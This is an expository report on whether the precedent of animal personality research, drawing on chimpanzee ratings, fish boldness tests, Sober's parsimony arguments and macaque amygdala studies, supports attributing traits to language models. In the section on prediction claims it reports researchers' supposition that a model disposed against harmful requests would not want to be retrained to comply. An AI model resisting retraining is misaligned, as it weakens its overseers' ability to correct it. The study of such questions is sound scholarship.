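# Where the animal personality precedent breaks down for language models

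## What a trait claim says about an animal or a language model

Animal personality research is the study of lasting differences in behavior between individuals of the same species. Biologists and psychologists have attributed traits such as boldness, aggressiveness and sociability to chimpanzees, dogs, fish and many other animals, none of which can describe themselves. More recently, researchers have begun to attribute traits to large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write by predicting one word after another. Some cite the animal work as a precedent, reasoning that if it is legitimate to call a chimpanzee timid based on its behavior, it should be legitimate to call a chatbot agreeable on the same grounds.

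Suppose zookeepers rate a chimpanzee as timid, and for years it holds back whenever a new object appears in its enclosure. Suppose also that a chatbot scores high on agreeableness in a personality questionnaire and is polite in most of its conversations. Both subjects are invented, but each has close counterparts in the research. Questionnaires for chimpanzees pair a trait word with a description of behavior. In *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees*, "Fearful" is described as overreacting to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing or running away. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* (Rawlings, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which chimpanzees reacted consistently to new things and other staged situations over two weeks and, in a separate study, over three years.

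Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. *Personality Research in Mammalian Farm Animals* (Finkemeier, Langbein and Puppe, 2018) describes it as ranging from kindness, trust and warmth to hostility, selfishness and distrust. Psychologists measure it with inventories, which are questionnaires with fixed items and scoring rules. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers now give such inventories to language models and derive trait profiles from the answers.

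For both the chimpanzee and the chatbot, the evidence for a trait is a record of behavior, summed up in a word people use for one another. When applied to a person, the word usually implies more than the record shows. Someone who calls a colleague timid expects her to hang back at the next party too, and assumes that something about her, perhaps a readiness to feel afraid, explains why. How much of this prediction and explanation does the evidence support for the chimpanzee, and how much for the chatbot?

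### Two meanings of "trait"

From here on, a trait means a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, on which individuals differ. If all chimpanzees shied from new objects to the same degree, shyness would be a fact about the species rather than a trait. A disposition is whatever in the subject makes it behave in a characteristic way when circumstances call for it. A timid chimpanzee still has the disposition while it is asleep. This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both a single internal state and a bundle of unrelated habits.

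Animal researchers disagree about whether a trait is a behavior or something that underlies it. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), reviewing the field in *Animal personality*, trace the disagreement to two disciplines. Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior serves survival and reproduction, usually mean a measured, repeatable aspect of what an individual does, such as how often it performs some act. Psychologists mean a construct that cannot be observed directly and must be inferred from measures. Ecologists also differ among themselves. *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research* contrasts their statistical definition, under which personality exists when individuals differ significantly in a behavior, a difference usually measured by repeatability, with verbal definitions that often add limits on how flexible each individual is.

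How a researcher defines a trait affects how they interpret a result. Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burns gave individual guppies three tests meant to measure boldness: release into an open arena, time taken to emerge from shelter, and response to a novel object. Results on the arena and shelter tests correlated with each other but not with results on the novel-object test. An ecologist who treats each measured behavior as a separate trait can report that guppies behave boldly in some contexts and not in others. A researcher who thinks boldness underlies the measured behaviors would ask whether the novel-object test measures boldness at all. Burns concluded that it should not be used to measure boldness in guppies.

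Psychologists call the underlying mistake the jingle fallacy, the use of one label for two functionally different traits. Descriptions of the chatbot risk this mistake because an inventory score and a courteous manner are both called "agreeable". The shared label is not evidence of a shared trait unless someone shows that models with higher scores also behave more agreeably.

### How a chatbot acquires its character

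A language model starts as a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, encode nothing useful. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters to make the network better at predicting what comes next in a very large body of mostly human text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no fixed role.

This kind of prediction takes more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and writing a lukewarm reference. To write that, they argue, it had to model what each character believed and wanted. Similarly, predicting the next post in a forum thread means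 modeling the poster's style and temperament.

Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean a character that a model learns to simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more precisely as the unobserved characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the writing. This is close to a trait in psychology, except that the regularity is in a speaker's text, and the model learns it because it helps with prediction. Here, a persona is a character, with a voice and attitudes, that a model can write as, such as a chatbot's default assistant character.

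A base model can already play a crude assistant. If a developer formats its input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, perhaps with some sample conversations in front (one early project used fourteen), the model continues the assistant's side. Developers then use post-training, a later stage in which they train the model on more such dialogues and adjust its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. They can also train it to have good manners, whereas no keeper trained the chimpanzee to be timid before rating it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the essay, acknowledges that the company trains its Claude models to chat conversationally and respond warmly.

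Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines one of the personas a model learned in pretraining, rather than simply installing a character. Some experiments support at least some continuity between the two stages. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when a model was trained further only on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about the assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal patterns linked to particular traits form early in pretraining and still influence the model after post-training. Post-training does still affect the trait profile. In the literature that *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reviews, larger post-trained models tend to show more pronounced and more consistent traits.

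Trait claims about a language model are ambiguous in a way that trait claims about a chimpanzee are not. "The chatbot is agreeable" might describe the network, which can also write villains and cranks, or the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute goals or values to the network but sensible to attribute them to the persona, much as a reader attributes them to a character in a novel. They are unsure whether the persona accounts for everything an AI assistant does.

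### Four claims of rising strength

A researcher who calls a chimpanzee timid or a chatbot agreeable may be making any of four claims. This report separates them because the word "trait" is used for all four, though the division is not standard in either field.

The weakest trait claim is the summary claim that the subject has behaved this way consistently. For the chimpanzee, it covers the occasions on which people watched it hold back. For the chatbot, it covers the conversations that someone sampled and the inventories that someone scored. Answering an inventory and being courteous are different behaviors, so they need separate summaries. A summary claim doesn't predict future behavior or describe the subject's internal workings. It can still be false, for instance if the keepers are repeating a reputation that the animal earned in one bad month.

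The prediction claim is that the subject will also behave this way in situations not yet observed. The chimpanzee will hesitate over a strange food or a stranger at the fence, and the chatbot will stay polite with an abusive user, or in a language in which nobody has tested it. Many uses of trait words need only this claim. For example, a zoo can use a trait to predict which animal will cope badly with a move without knowing why. Marks and colleagues defend talk of an assistant's psychology partly because it allows such predictions. If Claude has a preference against answering harmful requests, they say, one can predict that it will also not want to be retrained to comply with them. This is a bolder prediction than that a polite chatbot will stay polite in new conversations, because being retrained is so different from answering a request.

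A prediction may succeed because of the subject's circumstances rather than the subject itself, though. A chimpanzee may hold back from new objects because an aggressive neighbor is always present, and a chatbot may be polite because the company that deployed it put an instruction to be polite at the top of every conversation. Once a researcher has ruled out such explanations, the prediction claim implies a disposition, in the loose sense defined above.

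The inner-cause claim adds that one lasting internal state produces the behavior across situations. *Context Matters* (Noer, Needham and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can fail in an animal with real individual differences. Noer and colleagues followed psychologists in defining traits as "underlying dispositional factors", and tested 47 farmed mink with four novelties: a dog toy, a radio-controlled car that burst into noise when the mink came close, a mirror, and an unfamiliar male in the next cage. They timed each mink's approach in stages, from leaving the nest box to touching the novelty. Shyness was consistent across several of the tests, and because the mink had grown up in identical housing, differences in their surroundings were an unlikely explanation. But the pattern differed between the objects and the social stimuli, and between stages of the approach. Noer and colleagues concluded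 that no simple underlying factor could explain the shyness–boldness continuum, which might contain several traits. The zoo chimpanzee could likewise be timid in several situations without a single internal state producing all of that behavior.

On the patchwork alternative, the chatbot may have learned courteous phrasing from post-training dialogues and agreeable inventory answers from some other part of its training, with no common state behind them. The word "lasting" is also hard to apply to a chatbot. The parameters stay the same between conversations, but the model produces the persona anew each time from those parameters and the text it is given, so any lasting state would have to be a stable tendency of the network to produce that persona.

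The strongest claim is the same-kind claim, that the internal state is of the same kind as the one behind the human trait. For the chimpanzee, this would be a readiness to fear that works as it does in timid people, and for the chatbot, something like goodwill. One can accept an inner cause and still reject the same-kind claim, because a model might contain a single state that makes its replies agreeable but has little else in common with human kindness. The main rival explanation is extrapolation from text, in which the model produces the response that its training text makes likely, without having the state that the response would indicate in a person.

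### The checks on animal ratings, and their reach

Animal researchers' most basic check on a keeper's judgment is whether other raters agree. King and Figueredo, in *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, had 100 zoo chimpanzees rated on 43 adjectives and found an overall reliability between raters of .75, with single adjectives ranging from .55 to .81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rules out a private impression, but raters who agree could still share a bias. *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees* acknowledges that critics often fault ratings as subjective and anthropomorphic, and 41 of King and Figueredo's 43 adjectives do come from a taxonomy of the human Big Five. Weiss, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*, reply that the aim was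 to sample a wide range of traits and that the ratings need not produce the human dimensions. Ratings of rhesus macaques on the same kind of questionnaire gave six dimensions that did not match the human five.

The evidence that chimpanzee traits are stable over time is mixed. Rawlings and colleagues compared staff ratings of 50 chimpanzees with ratings of the same animals about ten years earlier. The animals' rank order was strongly stable on dominance but only poorly to moderately stable on the other five factors. The paper also cites a three-year study of 23 chimpanzees in which most single traits were quite stable but "fearful" was among the less stable ones, which weakens the case for timidity in particular as a lasting trait. The Gombe data are more encouraging. Eighteen Tanzanian field assistants, some with decades of experience, rated 128 wild chimpanzees, 24 of whom other observers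 had rated on a different questionnaire in 1973. Animals rated timid in 1973 tended to get lower openness scores from the field assistants nearly forty years later. However, those years separate the ratings more than the behavior, since most chimpanzees at Gombe die before forty and the field assistants must often have been rating from memory.

Researchers also check ratings against independently recorded behavior. An earlier validation of the questionnaire that Rawlings and colleagues used found that chimpanzees rated as dominant displayed and attacked more and submitted less. Openness was associated with play and, less obviously, with submissive behavior. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* lists several studies that collected ratings first and measured the matching behavior later. This design bears most directly on the claim that trait ratings predict behavior.

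Researchers can run versions of all three checks on a chatbot. Passing them would support the summary and prediction claims for an animal or a chatbot. It would not show that a single state lies behind the behavior, much less that the state is like a human one. To argue for that, animal researchers have relied on three other facts. Chimpanzees and humans had a common ancestor some six to eight million years ago, so a similarity between them may be inherited. Their brains contain related systems where researchers can look for the source of a trait. And a chimpanzee does not learn to be timid from human descriptions of timid people, whereas a language model does learn from such descriptions, which is the basis for the argument that its agreeableness is mimicry.

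## Evidence from shared ancestry

Drawing a conclusion about one individual from another requires some knowledge of how the two are connected. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000) illustrates this with a belly button and a purple bow tie. Anyone with a belly button can sensibly assume that other people have one, but owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that other people own one too. The inferences differ because we know how people come by belly buttons and bow ties. Sober argues that, similarly, a person's being in some mental state when behaving a certain way is not by itself a reason to ascribe that state to others who behave that way. Some further assumption has to connect the individuals, and for chimpanzees and people, common descent can supply it.

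### The argument from descent

The primatologist Frans de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, describes a chimpanzee named Georgia who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, mingle with her group, wait for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. De Waal sees this as mischief. A behaviorist, he writes, would say that the visitors' surprise and annoyance had simply rewarded her for spraying. Scientists have often preferred the second kind of explanation on grounds of parsimony, the principle that an explanation should make as few assumptions as possible. De Waal thinks parsimony favors the first kind for apes. Humans and apes are so closely related that a large mental gap between them would itself be a big assumption, so if they act alike, similar mental processes are probably the cause.

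Sober makes "fewer assumptions" precise with a method biologists use to reconstruct family trees. They prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Sparrows and robins have wings, but crocodiles do not. If the ancestor of all three had no wings, a tree on which sparrows and robins are the closest relatives requires only one change, while a tree that pairs robins with crocodiles requires at least two.

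The same count works for the mechanism behind a behavior. Suppose that people differ in how readily they shy from new objects because they differ in how readily they feel fear, and that chimpanzees show the same differences in behavior. The chimpanzees' differences could also come from fear, or they could come from something else, such as a reflex that stops some animals sooner than others without any fear. Suppose also that a remote ancestor of both species had neither mechanism and did not shy from new things.

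| History | Before the two lines split | Human line | Chimpanzee line | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both species have fear, by inheritance | gains fear | none | none | 1 |
| Humans have fear, chimpanzees the reflex, each evolved separately | none | gains fear | gains reflex | 2 |
| Humans have fear, chimpanzees the reflex, after a replacement | gains fear | none | swaps fear for reflex | 2 |

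Explaining fearful behavior in humans and chimpanzees by one shared mechanism requires a single evolutionary change, while explaining it by two different mechanisms requires at least two. This favors attributing fear to chimpanzees, because fear could be a homology, a likeness both species inherited from their common ancestor. But here the two species share a pattern of differences among individuals, so even a successful argument shows only that chimpanzees have the system in which timid and bold individuals differ. Keepers still have to use ratings and observation to find out where a particular chimpanzee falls in that range.

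This conclusion goes against a rule that has long guided the study of animal minds. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody should interpret an action as the exercise of a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, readers were already mistaking this for a rule of simplicity by 1899. Sober points out that Morgan thought the simplest hypothesis about animals was that they are just like us, and that he meant the canon to counteract it. Sober objects that the canon makes researchers less likely to credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but more likely to deny it one it has.

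In 2000 Sober also thought that Morgan's own defense of the canon, which drew on Darwin, failed, but he has since changed his mind. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, reject the usual view among philosophers that the defense is fatally flawed. So even Sober, who helped work out the method of counting evolutionary changes, does not think it disposes of Morgan's caution.

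### When the count comes out even

De Waal himself adds the condition that the two species be close relatives, and Sober adds that the behavior be homologous. Some ants take slaves, and so have people, but the family tree between them is full of species that do not, so the simplest history is one in which the behavior evolved twice. Some mechanism had to arise with it each time, which makes two changes whether or not the mechanisms are alike. The method therefore gives no support to the idea that ants and human slaveholders have similar motives, which Sober counts in its favor.

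Physical differences can also cancel the advantage of assuming a shared mental state. Suppose timidity depends on one arrangement of the nervous system in people and another in chimpanzees, and their remote ancestor had neither. Two physical changes must then have occurred. Either arrangement might produce fear, so the hypothesis of a shared mental state requires the same number of changes as its rival. This is one reason comparisons of brains matter to the argument.

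A third kind of tie arises when the human mechanism was built on top of an older one. Sober's example is the debate over whether chimpanzees, assumed to have beliefs and desires about things in the world, also form beliefs about what others believe and want. This second ability evolved once in either case, before humans and chimpanzees split or afterward in the human line alone, so the number of changes is the same. A similar problem arises for the timid chimpanzee if the remote ancestor already had the reflex. Fear then replaced the reflex once, before or after the split, and counting changes no longer favors either history. Behavior that chimpanzees would show only if they had the second ability could break the tie in Sober's case.

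Even where the count of evolutionary changes favors a shared mechanism, it doesn't establish how likely that mechanism is. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, grants that de Waal's hypothesis needs fewer evolutionary changes but doubts that this makes it more probable than its rival. He defends the more modest claim that the presence of a trait in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it. Evidence that moves a hypothesis from 10 percent to 30 percent supports it but still leaves it improbable. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, makes the same point about empathy. People comfort their young out of empathy, and chimpanzees also comfort theirs. This makes it more likely that the common ancestor felt empathy, but it does not show that empathy is highly likely in either the ancestor or chimpanzees.

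The argument also depends on the two species doing the same thing, and appearances can mislead. Rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when intimidated, and De Waal warns that someone who had not spent many hours watching them would mistake the grin for delight. He recommends using our likeness to other animals to form testable ideas, not as proof.

### Human dimensions in other species

If descent explains why animals have personalities like ours, the likeness should be strongest in our nearest relatives and fade with distance. *Personality Dimensions in Nonhuman Animals* (Gosling and John, 1999) reviewed 19 studies covering 12 species, using the human Big Five plus dominance and activity as a framework. Extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness recurred most widely across species, followed by openness. A separate conscientiousness dimension appeared only in chimpanzees. The review found modest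 evidence for a separate dominance dimension and hardly any for activity.

The conscientiousness result is what we would expect from shared ancestry, but it covers one dimension in one species. The method may also partly explain it. King and Figueredo's chimpanzee questionnaire took nearly all its adjectives from a human taxonomy, so conscientiousness could appear in its results, as it could not in a record of how fish swim.

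Later work on chimpanzees addresses part of this worry. The scale that Rawlings and colleagues used drew its descriptors from catalogs of chimpanzee behavior as well as from previous research and expert knowledge, and its six factors were still largely comparable with the human five. The match was looser for conscientiousness, where Rawlings and colleagues claim only some overlap with the nearest chimpanzee factor, "methodical", which covers being goal-oriented and taking care of oneself. They also review studies in which raters judged older chimpanzees to be less extraverted and neurotic than younger ones, and more agreeable and conscientious, much as in people. These age differences are better evidence of shared traits than a matching list of dimensions, because nothing in a questionnaire forces scores to vary with age as they do in people, although raters may have applied human expectations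 about aging.

Personality evidence is harder to interpret in species less closely related to humans. Rhesus macaques already depart from the five human personality factors, and fish researchers generally use a different set of traits, which *Fish personality* (Luchiari and Maximino, 2023) lists as boldness, exploration, activity, aggressiveness and sociability. Fish researchers have mostly started from observed behavior, whereas the chimpanzee work began largely from human personality theory. The lists would therefore differ somewhat even if the animals did not, so the difference between them is not a measure of evolutionary distance.

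### Seven fish in the same tank

A fairer test gives different species the same task. White, Pascall and Wilson (2019), in *Towards a comparative approach to the structure of animal personality variation*, did this with 1,479 fish from seven small freshwater species. They gave each fish several open-field trials, a standard procedure in which they put it in a bare tank and filmed it from above for about five minutes. They measured how far it swam, how much of the time it was moving, how much of the tank it covered and how long it stayed in the middle. If all four measures reflect boldness, a bold fish should score high on each of them.

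For each species, White and colleagues calculated the main axis of variation, the combination of the four measures on which individuals differed most. All four measures rose and fell together in only three species, the sheepshead swordtail, the black-barred limia and the common platy. In guppies and green swordtails, the fish that swam farthest tended to cover less of the tank and avoid the middle. White and colleagues interpret this as a stress response, with some fish racing along the walls looking for a way out. In zebrafish and red-tailed splitfins, the fish that otherwise looked bold kept to the edges. A researcher who measured only the distance swum might have called the farthest-swimming guppies and platies equally bold, although the guppies were probably trying to escape.

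Kinship did not predict how similar these main axes were. On a scale where 0 degrees means that two species have the same axis and 90 degrees means that their axes are unrelated, the sheepshead and green swordtails, which belong to the same genus, were 89 degrees apart. The sheepshead swordtail was only 34 degrees from the limia, a more distant relative. The margins of error on these angles are very wide. When White and colleagues compared the two largest axes together instead of one at a time, all seven species were fairly similar, and the more closely related ones were somewhat more so (a correlation of 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.57). Possibly every species has both a boldness trait and a stress trait, and species differ in which one dominates. White and colleagues find this explanation tempting but caution that their method forces the axes to be independent of each other,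 and that seven species are too few to generalize from.

Carter and Feeney (2012), in *Taking a Comparative Approach*, found a similar mixture in nine closely related species of damselfish on the Great Barrier Reef. A diver watched each young fish on a small patch of coral for three minutes and then pushed a pencil toward it. Across the whole sample, fish that swam more and strayed farther from shelter also fed more and were less easily startled by the pencil. The correlations within species varied from one species to another, but with only 10 to 15 fish per species, chance could account for much of that variation.

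These studies offer some support for a gradient, mostly from chimpanzees, but no reason to think that a trait word means the same thing in different species, even closely related ones.

### Traits without close kinship

Biologists attribute personality traits to animals only distantly related to humans. They call individual fish bold or shy, and do the same with insects and octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. If such claims required close kinship with humans, most of them would be unjustified.

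Some researchers think that kinship is a poor guide to how minds work, even among animals. Bownds (2009), in *Can evolution explain how minds work?*, reproduces parts of an essay in *Nature* in which Johan Bolhuis and Clive Wynne challenge the assumption that species with shared ancestry will have similar cognitive abilities. Young songbirds' attempts at song, for instance, gradually approach the adult version, much as infants' attempts at speech do. Starlings may even detect syntactic patterns in sound that non-human primates miss. These similarities to humans may be cases of convergence, in which a similar trait evolves separately in different species. *Evolution cannot explain how minds work* suggests that convergence may be the rule in animal cognition rather than the exception. Cognition and Culture's *A debate in Nature on Darwin and the mind* reports that de Waal and two other scientists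 wrote to *Nature* to defend evolutionary comparison. *Convergent? Minds?* explains that placing the changes in a trait on a family tree requires knowing which other species have the trait and which state was the original one. Both sides need this information to settle any given case.

Similar circumstances can plausibly produce similar personality patterns. Carter and Feeney cite a study of 61 parrot species that linked differences in exploration and in fear of novelty to diet and ecology. Luchiari and Maximino describe sticklebacks in which boldness and aggression were correlated only after exposure to predators. They also describe a study of wild zebrafish that found the same correlation in only one of five populations. If living with predators can create a trait pattern within a species, it could presumably create matching patterns in distantly related species.

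The summary claim about a bold octopus doesn't depend on kinship with humans. It needs only repeated observations of the same individuals, though it can fail for other reasons. In a study of brown rockfish that Luchiari and Maximino discuss, fish that inspected predators more also fed more, and the correlation still held ten days later, but by then the individuals' rankings had changed considerably. The prediction claim doesn't depend on kinship either, and it holds as far as anyone has tested it in new situations. The inner-cause claim is harder to establish, but the evidence for it would have to come from experiments on octopuses, and kinship with humans would add little.

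Only the same-kind claim depends on descent. Without homology, Sober's count gives no reason to think that an octopus's boldness works like a person's, since convergence can produce the same behavior through a different mechanism. Most biologists who call an octopus bold are not claiming that the two work alike. Supporters of trait claims about chatbots could therefore use the octopus as their precedent instead of the chimpanzee. It would support the summary and prediction claims well, but not the claim that a chatbot's agreeableness is of the same kind as a person's.

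### Whether learning from text counts as descent

A language model has no common ancestor with us, not even one as distant as the ancestor we share with octopuses. But it resembles us for a reason that an octopus doesn't, which is that developers trained it on human writing. If people had written differently, the model would write differently too, and this is the basis for treating the likeness as a kind of inheritance.

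Sober's account allows for common causes other than shared ancestry. "Genealogical relatedness is only an example", he writes in a 2000 paper quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. What matters is whether common causes act on both parties in a way that makes their states correlate. Evolving Thoughts' *Modus Darwin and the real modus darvinii* (2011), which criticizes Sober's related work on Darwin, considers dice, which resemble one another without biological ancestors and could be said to have a common ancestor only in the loose sense of a shared causal history. Animals also inherit some things by means other than genes. De Waal describes groups of wild chimpanzees that fish for termites with sticks and others that crack nuts with stones, skills that pass between generations by something like culture.

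Human writing could plausibly provide the required link, since people's dispositions shaped the text and the text shaped the model. The model might have learned more than phrasing from it. If predicting people's words requires modeling their minds, as Marks and colleagues argue, a network that accurately predicts timid people's words may have developed something that works a little like timidity.

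Language models learn from what people have written, but they don't inherit the mechanisms that produced it. Inheriting genes is closer to inheriting a recipe, which preserves the method, while learning from text is closer to tasting the dish and reproducing the flavor, possibly by another method. A chimpanzee that learns to fish for termites also learns by watching, but it probably ends up doing the task in the same way as the animal it watches because both inherited their brains and hands from the same ancestors. A language model has no such inheritance, and its architecture is very different from a brain.

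The human mechanism behind agreeableness arose once, in human ancestry, and whatever produces agreeable text in the model arose separately, during training. By Sober's count, that makes two origins whether or not the mechanisms are alike, the same tie as with the ants. Learning from text therefore isn't descent in the sense de Waal's argument relies on. However, the tie is not evidence that the mechanisms differ.

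A looser notion of inheritance also does little on its own to support the same-kind claim. Sober's 2018 paper uses the standard rule that an observation favors one hypothesis over another only if the first makes it more probable. We would expect agreeable text from a chatbot with something like goodwill, but we would expect it equally from one that extrapolates from its training data without any such state, since training adjusts the network until it produces text of that sort. The observation therefore barely separates the two hypotheses. To favor goodwill, a defender of the same-kind claim would need grounds for thinking that training on text tends to build mechanisms like the ones that produced it, and shared authorship of the text does not provide those grounds.

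Sober's 2026 article also distinguishes evidence that two things have a common cause from evidence about what that cause is like. At around 18 months, children begin sorting objects into categories and asking for the names of everything. The timing suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show whether that cause is a new way of representing the world. Similarly, if models with higher agreeableness scores also treated users more agreeably, that would be some evidence for a common cause, which the inner-cause claim requires. But the cause might be a training process that shaped the two behaviors separately, rather than a lasting state in the model.

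Language models can share ancestry with one another in the strict sense. When a developer post-trains two assistants from one base model, both start with copies of its parameters and so inherit its mechanisms. If both assistants are agreeable, one inherited mechanism is a simpler explanation than two that arose separately, provided the agreeableness was present before the copies diverged. If post-training introduced it in each assistant, simplicity no longer favors a shared mechanism. Researchers with access to the base model can examine this ancestor directly, whereas biologists have to infer what the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was like.

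## Evidence from brains and from inside language models

Common descent makes it plausible that timid monkeys and timid people are alike internally, but it doesn't show what they share or whether it causes their timid behavior. Animal researchers have studied these questions by scanning brains, tracing traits through family trees and altering brains to see whether behavior changes. The psychiatrist Ned Kalin, the psychologist Andrew Fox and their colleagues have done much of this work, studying anxious temperament in young rhesus macaques.

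### Anxious monkeys under threat and at home

To measure anxious temperament, the researchers take a young monkey out of the cage it shares with a companion and put it in a test cage. A stranger then stands 2.5 meters away, showing the monkey only her profile. Young macaques tend to freeze, which in the wild could keep a predator from noticing them. The researchers record how long the monkey freezes, how often it coos, which is somewhat like calling for help, and how much of the stress hormone cortisol is in its blood afterward. Monkeys that freeze for a long time, coo little and have high cortisol get high scores for anxious temperament. Psychiatrists study these monkeys because children who are similarly wary of strangers and new situations are more likely to develop anxiety disorders and depression.

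Fox, Shelton and colleagues (2008), in *Trait-Like Brain Activity during Adolescence Predicts Anxious Temperament in Primates*, tested whether the brains of anxious monkeys differ only when something frightens them. They screened 116 monkeys and scanned 35 whose freezing was consistently high, middling or low. Each monkey went through four sessions: near a stranger, alone in the test cage, alone in its home cage, and at home with its cage-mate. Before each session, the researchers injected a radioactive sugar that active brain cells absorb over about half an hour, so a scan under anesthesia afterward showed which regions had been active while the monkey was awake.

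In all four settings, monkeys with higher scores had more activity in the amygdala, the hippocampus and the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem region that helps control freezing. These differences appeared even at home, where nothing was frightening the monkeys, as expected if timidity is a stable trait. Amygdala activity was lower at home than in the test cage, but its link with temperament was not significantly weaker there. The amygdala finding passed a stricter statistical threshold, while the hippocampus and brainstem findings depend on a lenient one.

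The behavior was less unified than the name "anxious temperament" suggests. Monkeys that froze more tended to coo less, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and just missed statistical significance. No other pair of measures in the score was significantly correlated. Someone with only the behavioral and hormonal records might have concluded, as Noer and colleagues did about their mink, that no single factor lay behind them. Yet the combined score accounted for differences in amygdala activity better than any one measure did. The amygdala may contribute to several loosely connected responses and affect different ones in different monkeys.

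Temperament also predicted behavior years later. *Infant inhibited temperament in primates predicts adult behavior* (Fox, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used data from a program that tests macaques at three to four months of age. Infants counted as inhibited if they were below average in both activity and emotional displays such as cooing and barking. On average more than four years later, a technician who did not know the classifications offered 679 of the animals a treat by hand while averting her eyes. The animals classified as inhibited were more likely to refuse it. This is good evidence that temperament predicts later behavior, because the treat test differed from the infant test in both the situation and the behavior measured. Older animals refused less often, so the trait may soften with experience.

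Staff ratings, the method behind most claims about chimpanzee personality, predicted later behavior too. *Rhesus infant nervous temperament predicts peri-adolescent central amygdala metabolism & behavioral inhibition* reports that female monkeys rated more nervous in infancy froze more in front of the stranger as adolescents. It also reports the same link between freezing and amygdala activity at a second research center, in monkeys raised very differently.

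### What runs in families

Scans of related animals can help show which brain differences matter to a trait. Fox, Oler and colleagues (2015), in *Intergenerational neural mediators of early-life anxious temperament*, scanned 592 young monkeys from one large family tree. They estimated that the heritability of anxious temperament, the share of variation between individuals that genetic relatedness accounts for, was 0.29. In the 2021 study, which also had pedigrees for 4,433 infants, Fox and colleagues estimated the heritability of inhibition at 0.19. Most of the variation therefore has other sources, such as upbringing and measurement error.

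In the family data, the volume of a brain region was on average more heritable than its activity, about 0.5 against 0.2. In the parts of the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex where activity tracked temperament, the heritability of volume exceeded 0.6. But volume did not predict temperament in any region of the brain. A researcher who knew only that monkeys inherit both an anxious temperament and the size of their amygdala might well have wrongly linked the two.

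To find out which heritable differences in brain activity were relevant to anxious temperament, Fox and colleagues (2015) calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the same inherited differences are associated with two traits. They found genetic correlations between anxious temperament and activity in three connected areas: the orbitofrontal cortex with the neighboring insula, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (an extension of the amygdala), and the periaqueductal gray. They concluded that part of the inherited risk of anxiety probably acts through this circuit.

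A genetic correlation does not establish that the circuit causes the temperament, because the same genes might affect each separately. McNaughton and Lages (2024), in *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience*, an overview of a journal's special issue, quote Blizard and colleagues on a possible example in rats. Two strains that breeders had selected for how much the animals defecated in an open arena also came to differ in the nerves that serve the gut. Blizard and colleagues suggest that the same genes produced both differences, without one causing the other.

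### Altering the amygdala

Interventions solve this problem. In *Overexpressing Corticotropin-Releasing Factor in the Primate Amygdala Increases Anxious Temperament* (2016), Kalin, Fox and colleagues used a virus to carry extra copies of a gene into the upper part of the amygdala in five young monkeys. The gene codes for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which helps coordinate the stress response. About two months later, the monkeys' anxious temperament had increased relative to that of five cage-mates. Activity had also increased in the amygdala and other parts of the circuit. An examination of the brains about a year after surgery confirmed that the treated region still contained far more of the hormone than normal.

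In *Dorsal Amygdala Neurotrophin-3 Decreases Anxious Temperament in Primates* (2019), Fox, Souaiaia and colleagues measured gene activity in amygdala tissue from 46 monkeys and found that the gene NTRK3 was less active in the more anxious ones. NTRK3 codes for a receptor for neurotrophin-3, a protein that promotes the growth and adaptation of nerve cells. The researchers then used a virus to raise production of neurotrophin-3 in the amygdalas of five other monkeys. The treated monkeys' anxious temperament fell relative to that of five cage-mates.

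Both experiments were small. The increase in the 2016 experiment was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. In one version of the analysis the p-value was 0.04, and a two-tailed test would have doubled it to about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. In both experiments the cage-mates had no surgery, so surgery itself might have affected the treated monkeys. But surgery alone can hardly explain why temperament rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The results also fit earlier studies in which damage to the amygdala reduced anxious behavior.

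Three kinds of evidence support the inner-cause claim for monkeys: the brain difference is present across situations, the trait lasts for years, and changing the brain changes the trait. But the cause is not confined to one place or one substance. Fox and colleagues noted in 2015 that damage to any one of several regions reduces anxiety without abolishing it. These monkeys therefore have "one lasting internal state" only if that state can be the readiness of a whole circuit.

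### Homology without identity

The same work offers some support for the same-kind claim, since humans have a counterpart to the macaque circuit, and both species probably inherited it from a common ancestor. The 2008 paper by Fox and colleagues cites a study in which adults who had been inhibited at age two had stronger amygdala responses than other adults. The 2021 study sequenced the genomes of 106 monkeys and found that genes linked to neuroticism and depression in people were more strongly linked to inhibition in the monkeys than randomly chosen genes were. A short list of genes linked to human anxiety disorders did not show a stronger link than random genes.

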